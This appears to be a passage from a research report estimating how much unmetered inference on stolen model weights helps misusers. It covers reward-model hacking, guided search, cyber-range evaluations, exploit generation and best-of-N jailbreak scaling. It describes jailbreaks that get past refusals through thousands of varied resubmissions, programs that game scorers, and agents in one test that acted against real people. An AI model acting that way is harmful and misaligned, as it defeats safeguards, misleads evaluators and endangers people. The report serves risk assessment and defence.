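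To see how often this occurs, Yano and colleagues used six newer reward models to rescore the sets of 10,000 answers that Brown and colleagues had published. Correct answers usually had a higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. With one of the reward models, accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% at 32 attempts to 39.5% at 8,192, a modest gain for 256 times the inference. On the problems where reward hacking occurred, accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. Average accuracy can therefore rise while accuracy on some tasks falls steeply, and a misuser with one goal does not know which kind of task they have. They can learn little from the scores, because the top score keeps rising as the answers get worse.

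There are partial remedies. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to recognise typical answers and subtracted points from unusual ones. This kept accuracy on GSM8K at 81.1% with 512 attempts, though on BigBench-Hard the combined score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that stops sampling when the pattern of scores suggests that wrong answers are about to displace correct ones. A careful user can avoid most of the damage this way, but this often means leaving part of the sampling budget unused.

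A fraudster who uses a scoring model to pick the most convincing of 10,000 letters would have the same problem. The top letter may score highest because of a quirk in the model that has no effect on human readers.

### Feedback before an attempt is finished

An independent attempt succeeds only if every step in it succeeds, so the steps' probabilities multiply. Verifier-guided search keeps each step that passes its check and retries only those that fail, as in the earlier ten-step example. If each of D steps succeeds with probability q, independent sampling needs about (1/q)^D complete attempts on average, while guided search needs about D/q single-step attempts.

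*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for a simple task. A model writes a string of D symbols, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and succeeds only if every symbol is 0. If the verifier checks only complete strings, the model has to produce D × 2^D symbols on average. If it checks after each symbol, the average is 2D. For 20 symbols, these averages are about 21 million and 40. When only complete strings are checked, each independent attempt at 20 symbols has about a one-in-a-million chance of success, so a thief with 30,000 attempts would have about a 3% chance.

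Such savings require a verifier that can tell whether an unfinished attempt can still succeed. Botta and colleagues also construct a task in which the model's output gives no information until the whole string is right, as with a password. Without a verifier for partial strings, any method needs at least 2^(D−1) calls to the model on average.

Most real tasks fall between these two, because their feedback rules out only some dead ends. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads towards a proof. An intruder can tell that they have reached another machine on a network, but not whether it leads to the files they want.

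Errors in the feedback also build up. A checker that is right 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how seemingly harmless errors in a step-by-step checker can grow into complete failure during generation. The paper's method, like one that Botta and colleagues tested, lets the program go back and erase recent steps, which makes the search less dependent on any single check.

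Guided search gives the thief an advantage over a customer when the single steps are hard. It gives no such advantage on the 20-symbol task, where both would almost certainly fail with independent attempts and both would succeed with step-by-step checks. Suppose instead that a task has ten steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Independent attempts would succeed once in 10^30, which is out of anyone's reach, but guided search needs only about 10,000 tries at single steps. If a step takes a tenth of the tokens of a full attempt, the customer's 300 attempts allow 3,000 tries and a 0.1% chance of finishing. The thief's 30,000 attempts allow 300,000 tries, far more than enough. Good feedback can therefore make some tasks feasible on private hardware that remain infeasible under a customer's quota.

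### What guided search has gained in practice

The clearest measurements come from systems that search for better programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A language model writes candidate programs, an evaluator scores them, and the system feeds some of the better ones back to the model as starting points for the next round. The user usually supplies the evaluator.

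Several studies have compared this kind of search with independent sampling, and its advantage is often small. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, on four of them. A simple method that showed the model a random selection of earlier working programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. For one problem, changing the human-written formulation improved the result more than any choice of search method.

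Part of guided search's apparent advantage over independent sampling comes from counting proposals instead of tokens. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs that manage mobile networks, gave each method 64 proposals. Search with feedback kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. But a guided proposal uses more tokens, because the model reads earlier programs before writing a new one. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that one guided proposal used about six times as many tokens as one independent sample. They compared three guided methods with independent sampling on five tasks, using the same number of tokens for each method. Guided search won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. It won the other three by 23% to 28%, all on one geometry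 problem where small edits to a good program kept improving it. The guided methods were still improving when the comparison ended, so more tokens might have widened the gap.

These tasks are a weak test of the theory, because a fresh attempt at them usually produces a working program with a reasonable score. Guided search should help most where a fresh attempt almost never makes any progress. Still, the results suggest that a misuser cannot assume a large gain from feedback alone. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) also found that the best way to divide a budget between new starts and further refinement depends on the task, the method and the budget's size. Unlike a customer with a tight quota, who may have to guess, a thief with spare hardware can try several divisions.

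Searching against a faulty scorer is riskier than sampling against one, because the search builds on whatever the scorer rewards. On a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, the best program from search in the token study appeared five times as good as the best from independent sampling because it scheduled only three of the 300. In one run, the 69 top-ranked programs all used this trick. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the advantage shrank to 2%.

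### How verifiers differ between domains

An attacker's verifier must be fast and cheap enough to check answers at the rate the model produces them. The rarer correct answers are, the more reliable the verifier must be. The speeds below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Domain | What shows success | Time per check | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A proof checker | Seconds to minutes | Almost none, if the statement is the intended one |
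| Software | Tests, or a private copy of the program | Seconds to hours | Tests that miss faults, copies that differ from the real system |
| Fraud and persuasion | Replies or payments from real people | Hours to weeks | Chance, and differences between people |
| Biology and chemistry | Physical experiments | Days to weeks | Faulty technique, which can make a sound method fail |

Software is the harmful domain closest to mathematics, because a computer can check whether a program crashes thousands of times an hour and without anyone's knowledge. An attacker who can run the target software privately can discard failed attempts before touching a real system. But these checks are less dependable than proof checking in Lean. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave different results on the same code. An attack that works on a private copy may also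 fail against the real system because the version or settings differ, or because a defender notices. Private checks are more useful for finding flaws in widely used software than for breaking into one organisation's network, because the attacker cannot copy the network's layout in advance.

In fraud and persuasion, the only dependable verifier is the recipient. A language model can quickly write 10,000 versions of a letter, but finding out which works best means sending them. A fraudster would have to send each version to about 2,300 people to distinguish a 2% response rate from a 1% rate by the usual statistical standards. Testing all 10,000 would take 23 million recipients, any of whom might report the sender. Extra inference is more useful to a fraudster who writes one personal message to each of many victims, because that fraudster can pursue whoever replies without knowing which message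 is best. The fraudster is then limited by the supply of addresses and accounts and by the work of handling replies, and stolen weights only partly relieve those limits.

In biology and chemistry, the attempts that count are experiments. A model might suggest thousands of approaches overnight, but a person with one workplace can test only a few at a time. If each suggestion had a 1% chance of working, someone who completed one test in each of 39 working sessions would have a 32% chance of at least one success, and thousands of further suggestions would not change that. Scoring models can rank the suggestions before testing, subject to the errors already described. When an experiment fails, a beginner also often cannot tell whether the instructions were wrong or they followed them badly, so they don't know whether to drop the suggestion.

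### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest public test of language models in a real laboratory is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, chosen to model skills that have both peaceful and harmful uses. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so they cannot explain a weak result.

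Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had internet access but no models (6.6%), a difference well within chance (P = 0.759). The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was too small to settle whether models help. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

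The trial compared access to models with no access, so it did not measure the effect of the unmetered access a thief gains. Participants could repeat each task as often as they liked, but nobody sampled on a large scale or used more than a paying customer easily could have. The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, equal to 70 attempts of 20,000 tokens each, and the average was 23 prompts a day.

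The trial offers some evidence about what held the novices back. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful. This is weak evidence against a benefit from volume, since those who struggled may have asked more questions. It is more telling that the models often gave wrong details on one of the harder tasks. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. They had answers but could not tell which were correct, the same gap that Brown and colleagues measured on MATH. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video shows hands-on technique.

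A thousand more answers would not have solved either problem for these participants. The result is weaker evidence about other users and later systems. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, particularly where people connect models to better tools or automated laboratories. Experienced scientists can also reject bad suggestions on sight, so they have a verifier that the novices lacked. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why trained researchers have reported more success with AI.

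## How much do larger budgets improve current models?

In the 2024 repeated-sampling experiments, models mostly wrote one answer per attempt. Current models work as agents that run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. A single attempt can use tens of millions of tokens, so a larger budget can pay for longer attempts as well as more of them. The cost of each improvement also matters, because a customer can buy a $10 improvement as easily as a thief can.

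### Longer attempts

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 12 models on seven benchmarks. It comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The researchers ran six of the models, three successive versions each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five of the benchmarks under identical conditions. These five cover command-line work (TerminalBench), changes to real software (SWE-Bench Pro), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical conversations (HealthBench). The other two test cyberattack skills, and for these the researchers reused AISI's earlier results on an overlapping set of models.

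In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at each task. The software showed the model whether each submitted answer was right in five of the attempts, but not in the other five. One attempt could use 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and include up to 999 submitted answers. When the text grew too long, the model summarised the earlier parts and continued from the summary. An attempt ended early if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

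The table shows how much average performance rose as the budget increased from the top of the usual range in published evaluations to the largest in the study.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
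| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improves performance on those benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench scores, by contrast, stayed almost flat while the budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little where feedback is weak or absent.

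The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems, each worth more than eight percentage points, and the gain varied widely between models. Newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

Some scores were still rising at the largest token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if its gain over the last doubling of the budget was equivalent to at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on a set of narrow cyber tasks at 50 million tokens. The researchers used one simple agent program and no verifier-guided search, so a skilled user might get more from the same number of tokens.

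### The value of knowing that an answer is wrong

Letting the model submit further answers within a single attempt raised success on all five benchmarks, by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and up to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25.2 points when the model was told that its last answer was wrong and 9.3 points when it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

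A likely reason is that the models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam. They could run code on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, which let them find some of their mistakes without help.

Even the 9.3 points may overstate what a user without a verifier would gain. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, although neither the model nor a user would have known which one. When they counted only the first or the last answer, the success rate without feedback fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. On MATH, Brown and colleagues measured the same gap between producing a correct answer and identifying it.

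Most attempts also ended before the tokens ran out. Without feedback, more than 90% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench stopped because the model was repeating itself. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, 90% of the gain from further answers came within the first three. A larger token limit would have done little for attempts that ended in repetition, because the model had no new ideas. Starting over might have helped, since the model could have tried a different approach.

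### One long attempt or ten short ones

Let q(t) be the chance that an attempt of t tokens succeeds. If a user splits a total budget B equally between k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − q(B/k))^k

Suppose an attempt at a long task succeeds 50% of the time with 10 million tokens but only 2% of the time with 1 million. Splitting the 10 million tokens across ten short attempts gives an 18% chance of at least one success, so a single long attempt is much better. Splitting would be better only if each short attempt succeeded more than 6.7% of the time.

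For a question that needs one good idea, though, many short attempts work better than one long attempt. If an attempt succeeds 30% of the time with 5 million tokens and 25% of the time with half a million, ten independent short attempts use the same 5 million tokens and have a 94% chance of at least one success.

McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison at each benchmark's full budget, averaged over the six models.

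| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten attempts, each a tenth as long |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Splitting the token budget across several attempts helped a great deal on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, but only slightly on the three tool-based ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten attempts began to outperform one at a total budget of only about 219,000 tokens. On the tool-based benchmarks, this happened only near the upper end of the budgets tested, because short attempts ran out of tokens before making much progress.

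The HealthBench figure is doubtful. A language model graded the answers, and in a check against two stronger models it overrated 17% of them by more than 0.2, on a scale where full marks are 1, and underrated about as many. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average score, but here a task counted as solved if any one of ten attempts scored above a threshold. One overrated answer could turn a failure into a success, while an underrated one made no difference if another attempt passed. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is sounder, since the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a similar check.

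On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget into short attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, and Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. The researchers interpret this to mean that newer models make better use of a long attempt. Part of the trend may instead arise because newer models solve more tasks in one attempt, which leaves fewer for further attempts to solve. The trend is rough because it is based on only six models.

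### What remains of the 2024 argument

In *Large Language Monkeys*, repeated attempts more than tripled the share of software issues that one model solved. This suggests that unmetered access could be dangerous, because a thief with no limit on attempts might expect a similar proportional gain from a stolen frontier model.

That expectation is too high for current models on tasks of this kind. A model that solves 67% of a benchmark in one long attempt cannot double its score, however many attempts it gets. Long attempts also take far more compute. A thousand attempts use 20 million tokens if each is 20,000 tokens long, and 50 billion if each is 50 million. Hardware that could generate the first thousand in a day would need almost seven years for the second.

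The newer results don't rule out a benefit from making more attempts. McFadyen and colleagues held the total budget fixed, so longer attempts meant fewer of them, but a thief with enough hardware could increase both length and number. In the long-task example, ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would have a 99.9% chance of at least one success. The study also used at most ten attempts per task, too few to show how many tasks a model solves so rarely that 30,000 attempts would do better than 300.

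A larger budget helps a current model first by letting each attempt run long enough, and only after that by allowing repeated attempts. People without stolen weights can also afford long attempts. In AISI's cyber tests, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Larger budgets have improved results on cyber tasks more steadily than on most others. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published tests of recent models on narrow tasks, each isolating a skill such as exploiting a weak web application. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit per attempt rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluation limited to 10 million tokens per attempt would have underestimated the models' ability.

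AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a hundredfold increase, which is between six and seven doublings, would add about 36 points.

This line can't continue forever, since success rates can't exceed 100%. AISI also calculated the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises because the extra tokens increasingly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

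As with the power law in repeated sampling, the rise is steady because tasks differ in how much compute they need. AISI compared 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks by the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve them. A task that takes a skilled person twice as long needed roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Each increase in budget therefore lets models solve some longer tasks, and the average rises smoothly. For a single long task, the budget works more like a threshold. AISI reports that no model completed its simulated company network, The Last Ones, with less than 30 million tokens.

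*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) tested seven models on two networks. The Last Ones requires 32 steps, ending in the theft of protected data, and a simulated industrial control system requires seven. When the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The user needed no particular skill to get this gain. The best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps, which the researchers equated with about six hours of an expert's work. On the industrial network, the newest models averaged fewer than two of the seven steps.

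A better model made more difference than a larger budget. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8, almost six times as many. Using ten times the tokens multiplied the number of steps by at most 1.6. A thief gains from both the better model and the larger budget, but a customer of the same model also gets the first benefit.

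Soon afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went further. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives 3 complete takeovers of The Last Ones in 10 attempts, with performance still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens. A newer version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial network in 3 of 10, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

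At these rates, a few attempts are enough. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success, and another thousand can add at most 3 percentage points. The same model also solved the six longest of AISI's narrow tasks every time with only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Both results fit the earlier calculation that a thief gains most on tasks of intermediate difficulty. As models improve, tasks in that range become easy for them, and harder tasks become intermediate.

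### Models released since the summer of 2026

Fewer public results are available for newer models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people. AISI resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

In December, AISI published results from a harder network called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke in on every completed attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median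 cost of $168. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429.

Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time on this network. If so, two attempts would have at least a 95% chance of producing a success. A customer could afford both, so unlimited sampling adds almost nothing here. It could still matter for GPT-5.6 Sol, because a short run of failures doesn't show whether a task is impossible or just very hard.

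AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, which a thief could also do but an ordinary customer could not. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the effect of removing refusals and filters than about the effect of extra attempts. The network was also easier to attack than a real one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

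### Exploit writing and the supply of tokens

In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan described an experiment in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. Two models wrote exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software) for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. Heelan reports that they produced more than 40 working exploits across six scenarios of varying difficulty. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Claude Opus 4.5 in four.

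Each model had ten attempts of up to 30 million tokens, and most of the challenges took less than an hour. A full attempt with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. GPT-5.2 needed about 50 million tokens and just over three hours to solve the hardest scenario. That attempt cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the attempts Heelan ran in parallel. As the challenges got harder, using more tokens kept producing solutions, and Heelan ran out of money before the results stopped improving.

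Heelan concludes from this that people should prepare for a state or criminal group to be limited by the number of tokens it can process in a given time, rather than by the number of hackers it employs. Heelan sets two conditions for a task to reach that point. The model must be able to search for a solution without human help, which takes suitable tools, a place to try things out and enough ability to learn from the results. It must also have a fast and accurate way to check solutions without a human. Exploit writing meets both conditions because a program can test whether an exploit works.

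The experiment supports the claim for small programs. Heelan acknowledges that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome or Firefox and is at most a tenth as complex. The exploits also relied on known gaps in the protective measures, rather than on a new, general way to defeat any of them. Heelan expects models to manage larger targets but says nobody can be sure until someone uses enough tokens to test it. Heelan therefore wants AI companies to publish what their models achieve with billions of tokens against real, well-defended software, even if they achieve nothing.

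If Heelan is right, tokens matter more to attackers than they used to, but stealing weights is only one way to get them. A paying customer of a large provider may be able to process more tokens per hour than a thief with a few machines. Stolen weights help an attacker who has a great deal of hardware, or whose work the provider would have noticed and stopped.

### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

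A large private budget would be more worrying if extra tokens helped attackers more than the people who investigate attacks. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, conclude from their tests that offensive tasks do gain more. The offensive test was Cybench, a set of 39 hacking puzzles, and the defensive test was 31 questions about break-ins at a fictional company, which the models answered by searching its security logs. From completed attempts, they calculated what each model would have scored if every attempt had stopped at $0.80. The table shows how many points the spending above $0.80 added.

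| Model | Offensive puzzles | Defensive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Two of the four models gained more on the defensive questions than on the offensive puzzles, but one of them, DeepSeek v4 Pro, should be left out of the comparison. Its limit on the puzzles was $0.75, so it could not have shown a gain above $0.80. The other models' gains depend heavily on how much room they had left to improve. GPT-5.5 had already solved 91.5% of the puzzles for less than $0.80, and Opus 4.8 had already earned 91.3% of the defensive points.

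Only DeepSeek v4 Flash had substantial room to improve on both the puzzles and the defensive questions. It improved from 76.1% to 86.3% on the puzzles and stayed at 73.0% on the questions. In a separate run with twice the spending limit, it gained 0.9 points on the questions, a difference well within what chance could produce. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that a model that has missed the key evidence in a defensive attempt tends to spend the extra money on searches of little use.

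The defensive scores have another weakness, because the questions have been public for years. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 earned about half the points without access to the logs, presumably because they had seen the answers in training. A task that a model solves from memory can't show much benefit from a larger budget. The study therefore gives some reason to expect a difference between attack and defence, but most of the evidence for it comes from one model.

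Refusals affected success rates much more than spending did. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the offensive puzzles, so a larger budget would not have helped a customer using it. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. Its success rate rose from 9.4% to 87.2% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, although Kassianik and colleagues caution that other conditions may have changed between the two runs.

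### When the target can respond

Most of these tests gave the attacker two advantages that a real target may not offer. The first is a verifier, which confirms when an attempt has succeeded. In AISI's cyber tests, the software signalled when the model had completed a task, and in Cybench, finding a puzzle's hidden code proves success. Real intruders get only partial feedback of this kind.

The second is that models faced no consequences for failure. AISI notes that The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalize models for actions that would set off security alerts. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests that include active defenders. Heelan distinguishes work that an attacker can finish in private from work inside someone else's network, where one wrong action can end the whole operation. Heelan considers the exploit experiment much less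 informative about work inside a network.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that each attempt on a live target succeeds with probability p, and that with probability d the defenders notice it and shut the attacker out for good. Otherwise the attacker can try again. The chance of success within k attempts is:

p / (p + d) × [1 − (1 − p − d)^k]

As k grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and the chance levels off at p/(p + d). With p at 1% and d at 5%, the ceiling is 17%, and 50 attempts get close to it. A customer with 300 attempts and a thief with 30,000 have the same chance. If the target is harder, with p at 0.01%, the thief would have a 95% chance without defenders and the customer 3%. With a 5% risk of detection per attempt, both have a 0.2% chance. To do better, the attacker has to raise p or lower d, perhaps by rehearsing on a private copy of the target's software.

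There is little public evidence on the size of d for current models. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of realistic test networks from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, included some defences. It found that models overlooked the less obvious ways in, struggled with long sequences of steps after a break-in and left warning signs under defensive pressure. Results also differed widely between attempts at the same task. This variation helps an attacker who can try many times, but the warning signs make each further attempt riskier. The tested models predate GPT-6 Astra, and later models may be harder to detect.

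Defenders don't always remove an intruder completely. RAND observed one AI model build on the progress a different model had made on the same system, which saved time and money. If an organisation closes only part of a breach, later attempts start from a better position, so persistence helps more than the formula implies. The ceiling also doesn't apply to an attacker with many acceptable targets, because detection by one organisation need not end the attempts on others.

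## What do repeated jailbreak attempts show?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Some refusals are consistent, like Claude Fable 5's on the hacking puzzles in Kassianik and colleagues' tests, but in other cases the model eventually answers if the user keeps asking. Refusals are random outputs like any other, so a model that answers a forbidden request once in a thousand tries will probably answer someone who tries several thousand times.

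### Resubmitting refused requests

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and submitted up to 10,000 random variations of each. It reported the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked. This is the same measure as coverage, but counts answered requests instead of solved problems.

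When the researchers made each request once in plain words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one of 159 (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none, but repeated attempts changed these results.

| Attempts per request | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 41% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 63% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 89% | 78% | 50% |

Repeated attempts were fairly cheap. A run of 100 cost about $9 with GPT-4o and $14 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a run of 10,000 cost $866 and $1,352, respectively. These figures include the cost of running the model that graded the answers.

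Varied attempts worked better than exact repeats. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 varied attempts succeeded on 24% of the requests, 3.5 times the rate for 500 repeats of the plain wording. Requests that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between most pairs of models. As on other benchmarks, this spread of difficulty makes the average success rate rise more slowly as attempts increase.

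The rates overstate how often someone misusing the model would get something useful. Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand, but they counted any relevant information as a success, even if the answer was incomplete, though they describe most of the successes as comprehensive. They graded whether an answer was harmful, not whether its instructions would work.

Prompts that had worked once were also unreliable. When the researchers resubmitted them unchanged, the prompts worked again only about 20% of the time, averaged over text, image and audio inputs. For text, the rate ranged from 15% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even 20% is well above the success rate of a fresh attempt at a typical request, since 100 attempts all failed for about half the requests to GPT-4o. So some versions of a request were probably much more likely to work than others, though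 few worked reliably.

### A dispute over the curve

To describe how success grew with the number of attempts, N, Hughes and colleagues fitted a curve with two positive constants, a and b:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

This formula is a rearrangement of the one Brown and colleagues used for coverage. Fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, it predicted the final success rates, at 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with high success rates. The researchers attribute part of this to a step in their method that assigned no chance of success to any request for which the first 1,000 attempts had all failed.

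A later paper derives a similar curve from an assumption about the requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success per attempt follows a beta distribution across requests, as Kazdan and colleagues did for repeated sampling in general. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then follows from the share after a smaller number, n:

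1 − ASR(N) ≈ (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

The constant α is smaller when more requests have a near-zero chance of success per attempt. From 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points. Treating each request's observed success rate as exact gave an error of 12.04 points, because requests with no successes in 100 attempts were then assumed to have no chance of success. Feng and colleagues also found that small tests can rank attacks wrongly. One attack method did worse than another on a single attempt but better from 15 attempts onwards.

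Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that success sometimes grows much faster than this. Under strong attacks on weaker models, the unbroken share after N attempts followed a power law multiplied by an exponential:

1 − ASR ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The power law dominates at first, and the exponential dominates once N is large compared with 1/μ. The proposed explanation is that the attack leaves even the safest request with some minimum chance of a harmful answer, so repeated attempts soon produce one for every request. Results for a stronger GPT model still followed the power law under attack.

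Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the fixed exponent and the switch. In Biroli's data the exponent drifted upwards, from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 within the first thousand, with no sign of settling. The proposed reason is that the logarithm of the chance per attempt follows a bell curve across requests. That distribution has fewer nearly impossible requests than a beta distribution, so the unbroken share eventually falls faster than any fixed power law. If the bell curve has mean −m and standard deviation s, the exponent at large N is roughly:

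(ln N − m) / s²

Biroli attributes the reported switch to the small size of the test sets. Any finite set has a hardest request. Once the others have given way, the curve shows only that one request, and the chance that a single request holds out always falls exponentially. In a set of P requests whose hardest has a chance p per attempt, the unbroken share at that stage is:

(1 − p)^N / P

Biroli tested this by drawing random subsets from 400 harmful requests. The switch came later in larger subsets, as expected if the size of the set causes the switch. This is good evidence that a small test set can produce the pattern. Halder and colleagues used a different class of attack, which Biroli's model does not cover, so this doesn't refute their work.

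The evidence for the drifting exponent comes from small models. Biroli tested five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion weights, and ran only two of them to 10,000 attempts. Biroli also adjusted the strength of the variations to give a typical success rate of 1% to 5%, and most of the tests used variations that require access to the weights. When people checked one model's answers, they found that only 14% of those flagged by the main automated judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The curve fitted well with either judge, but the success rates are a poor measure of real harm.

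### Why the shape matters to a defender

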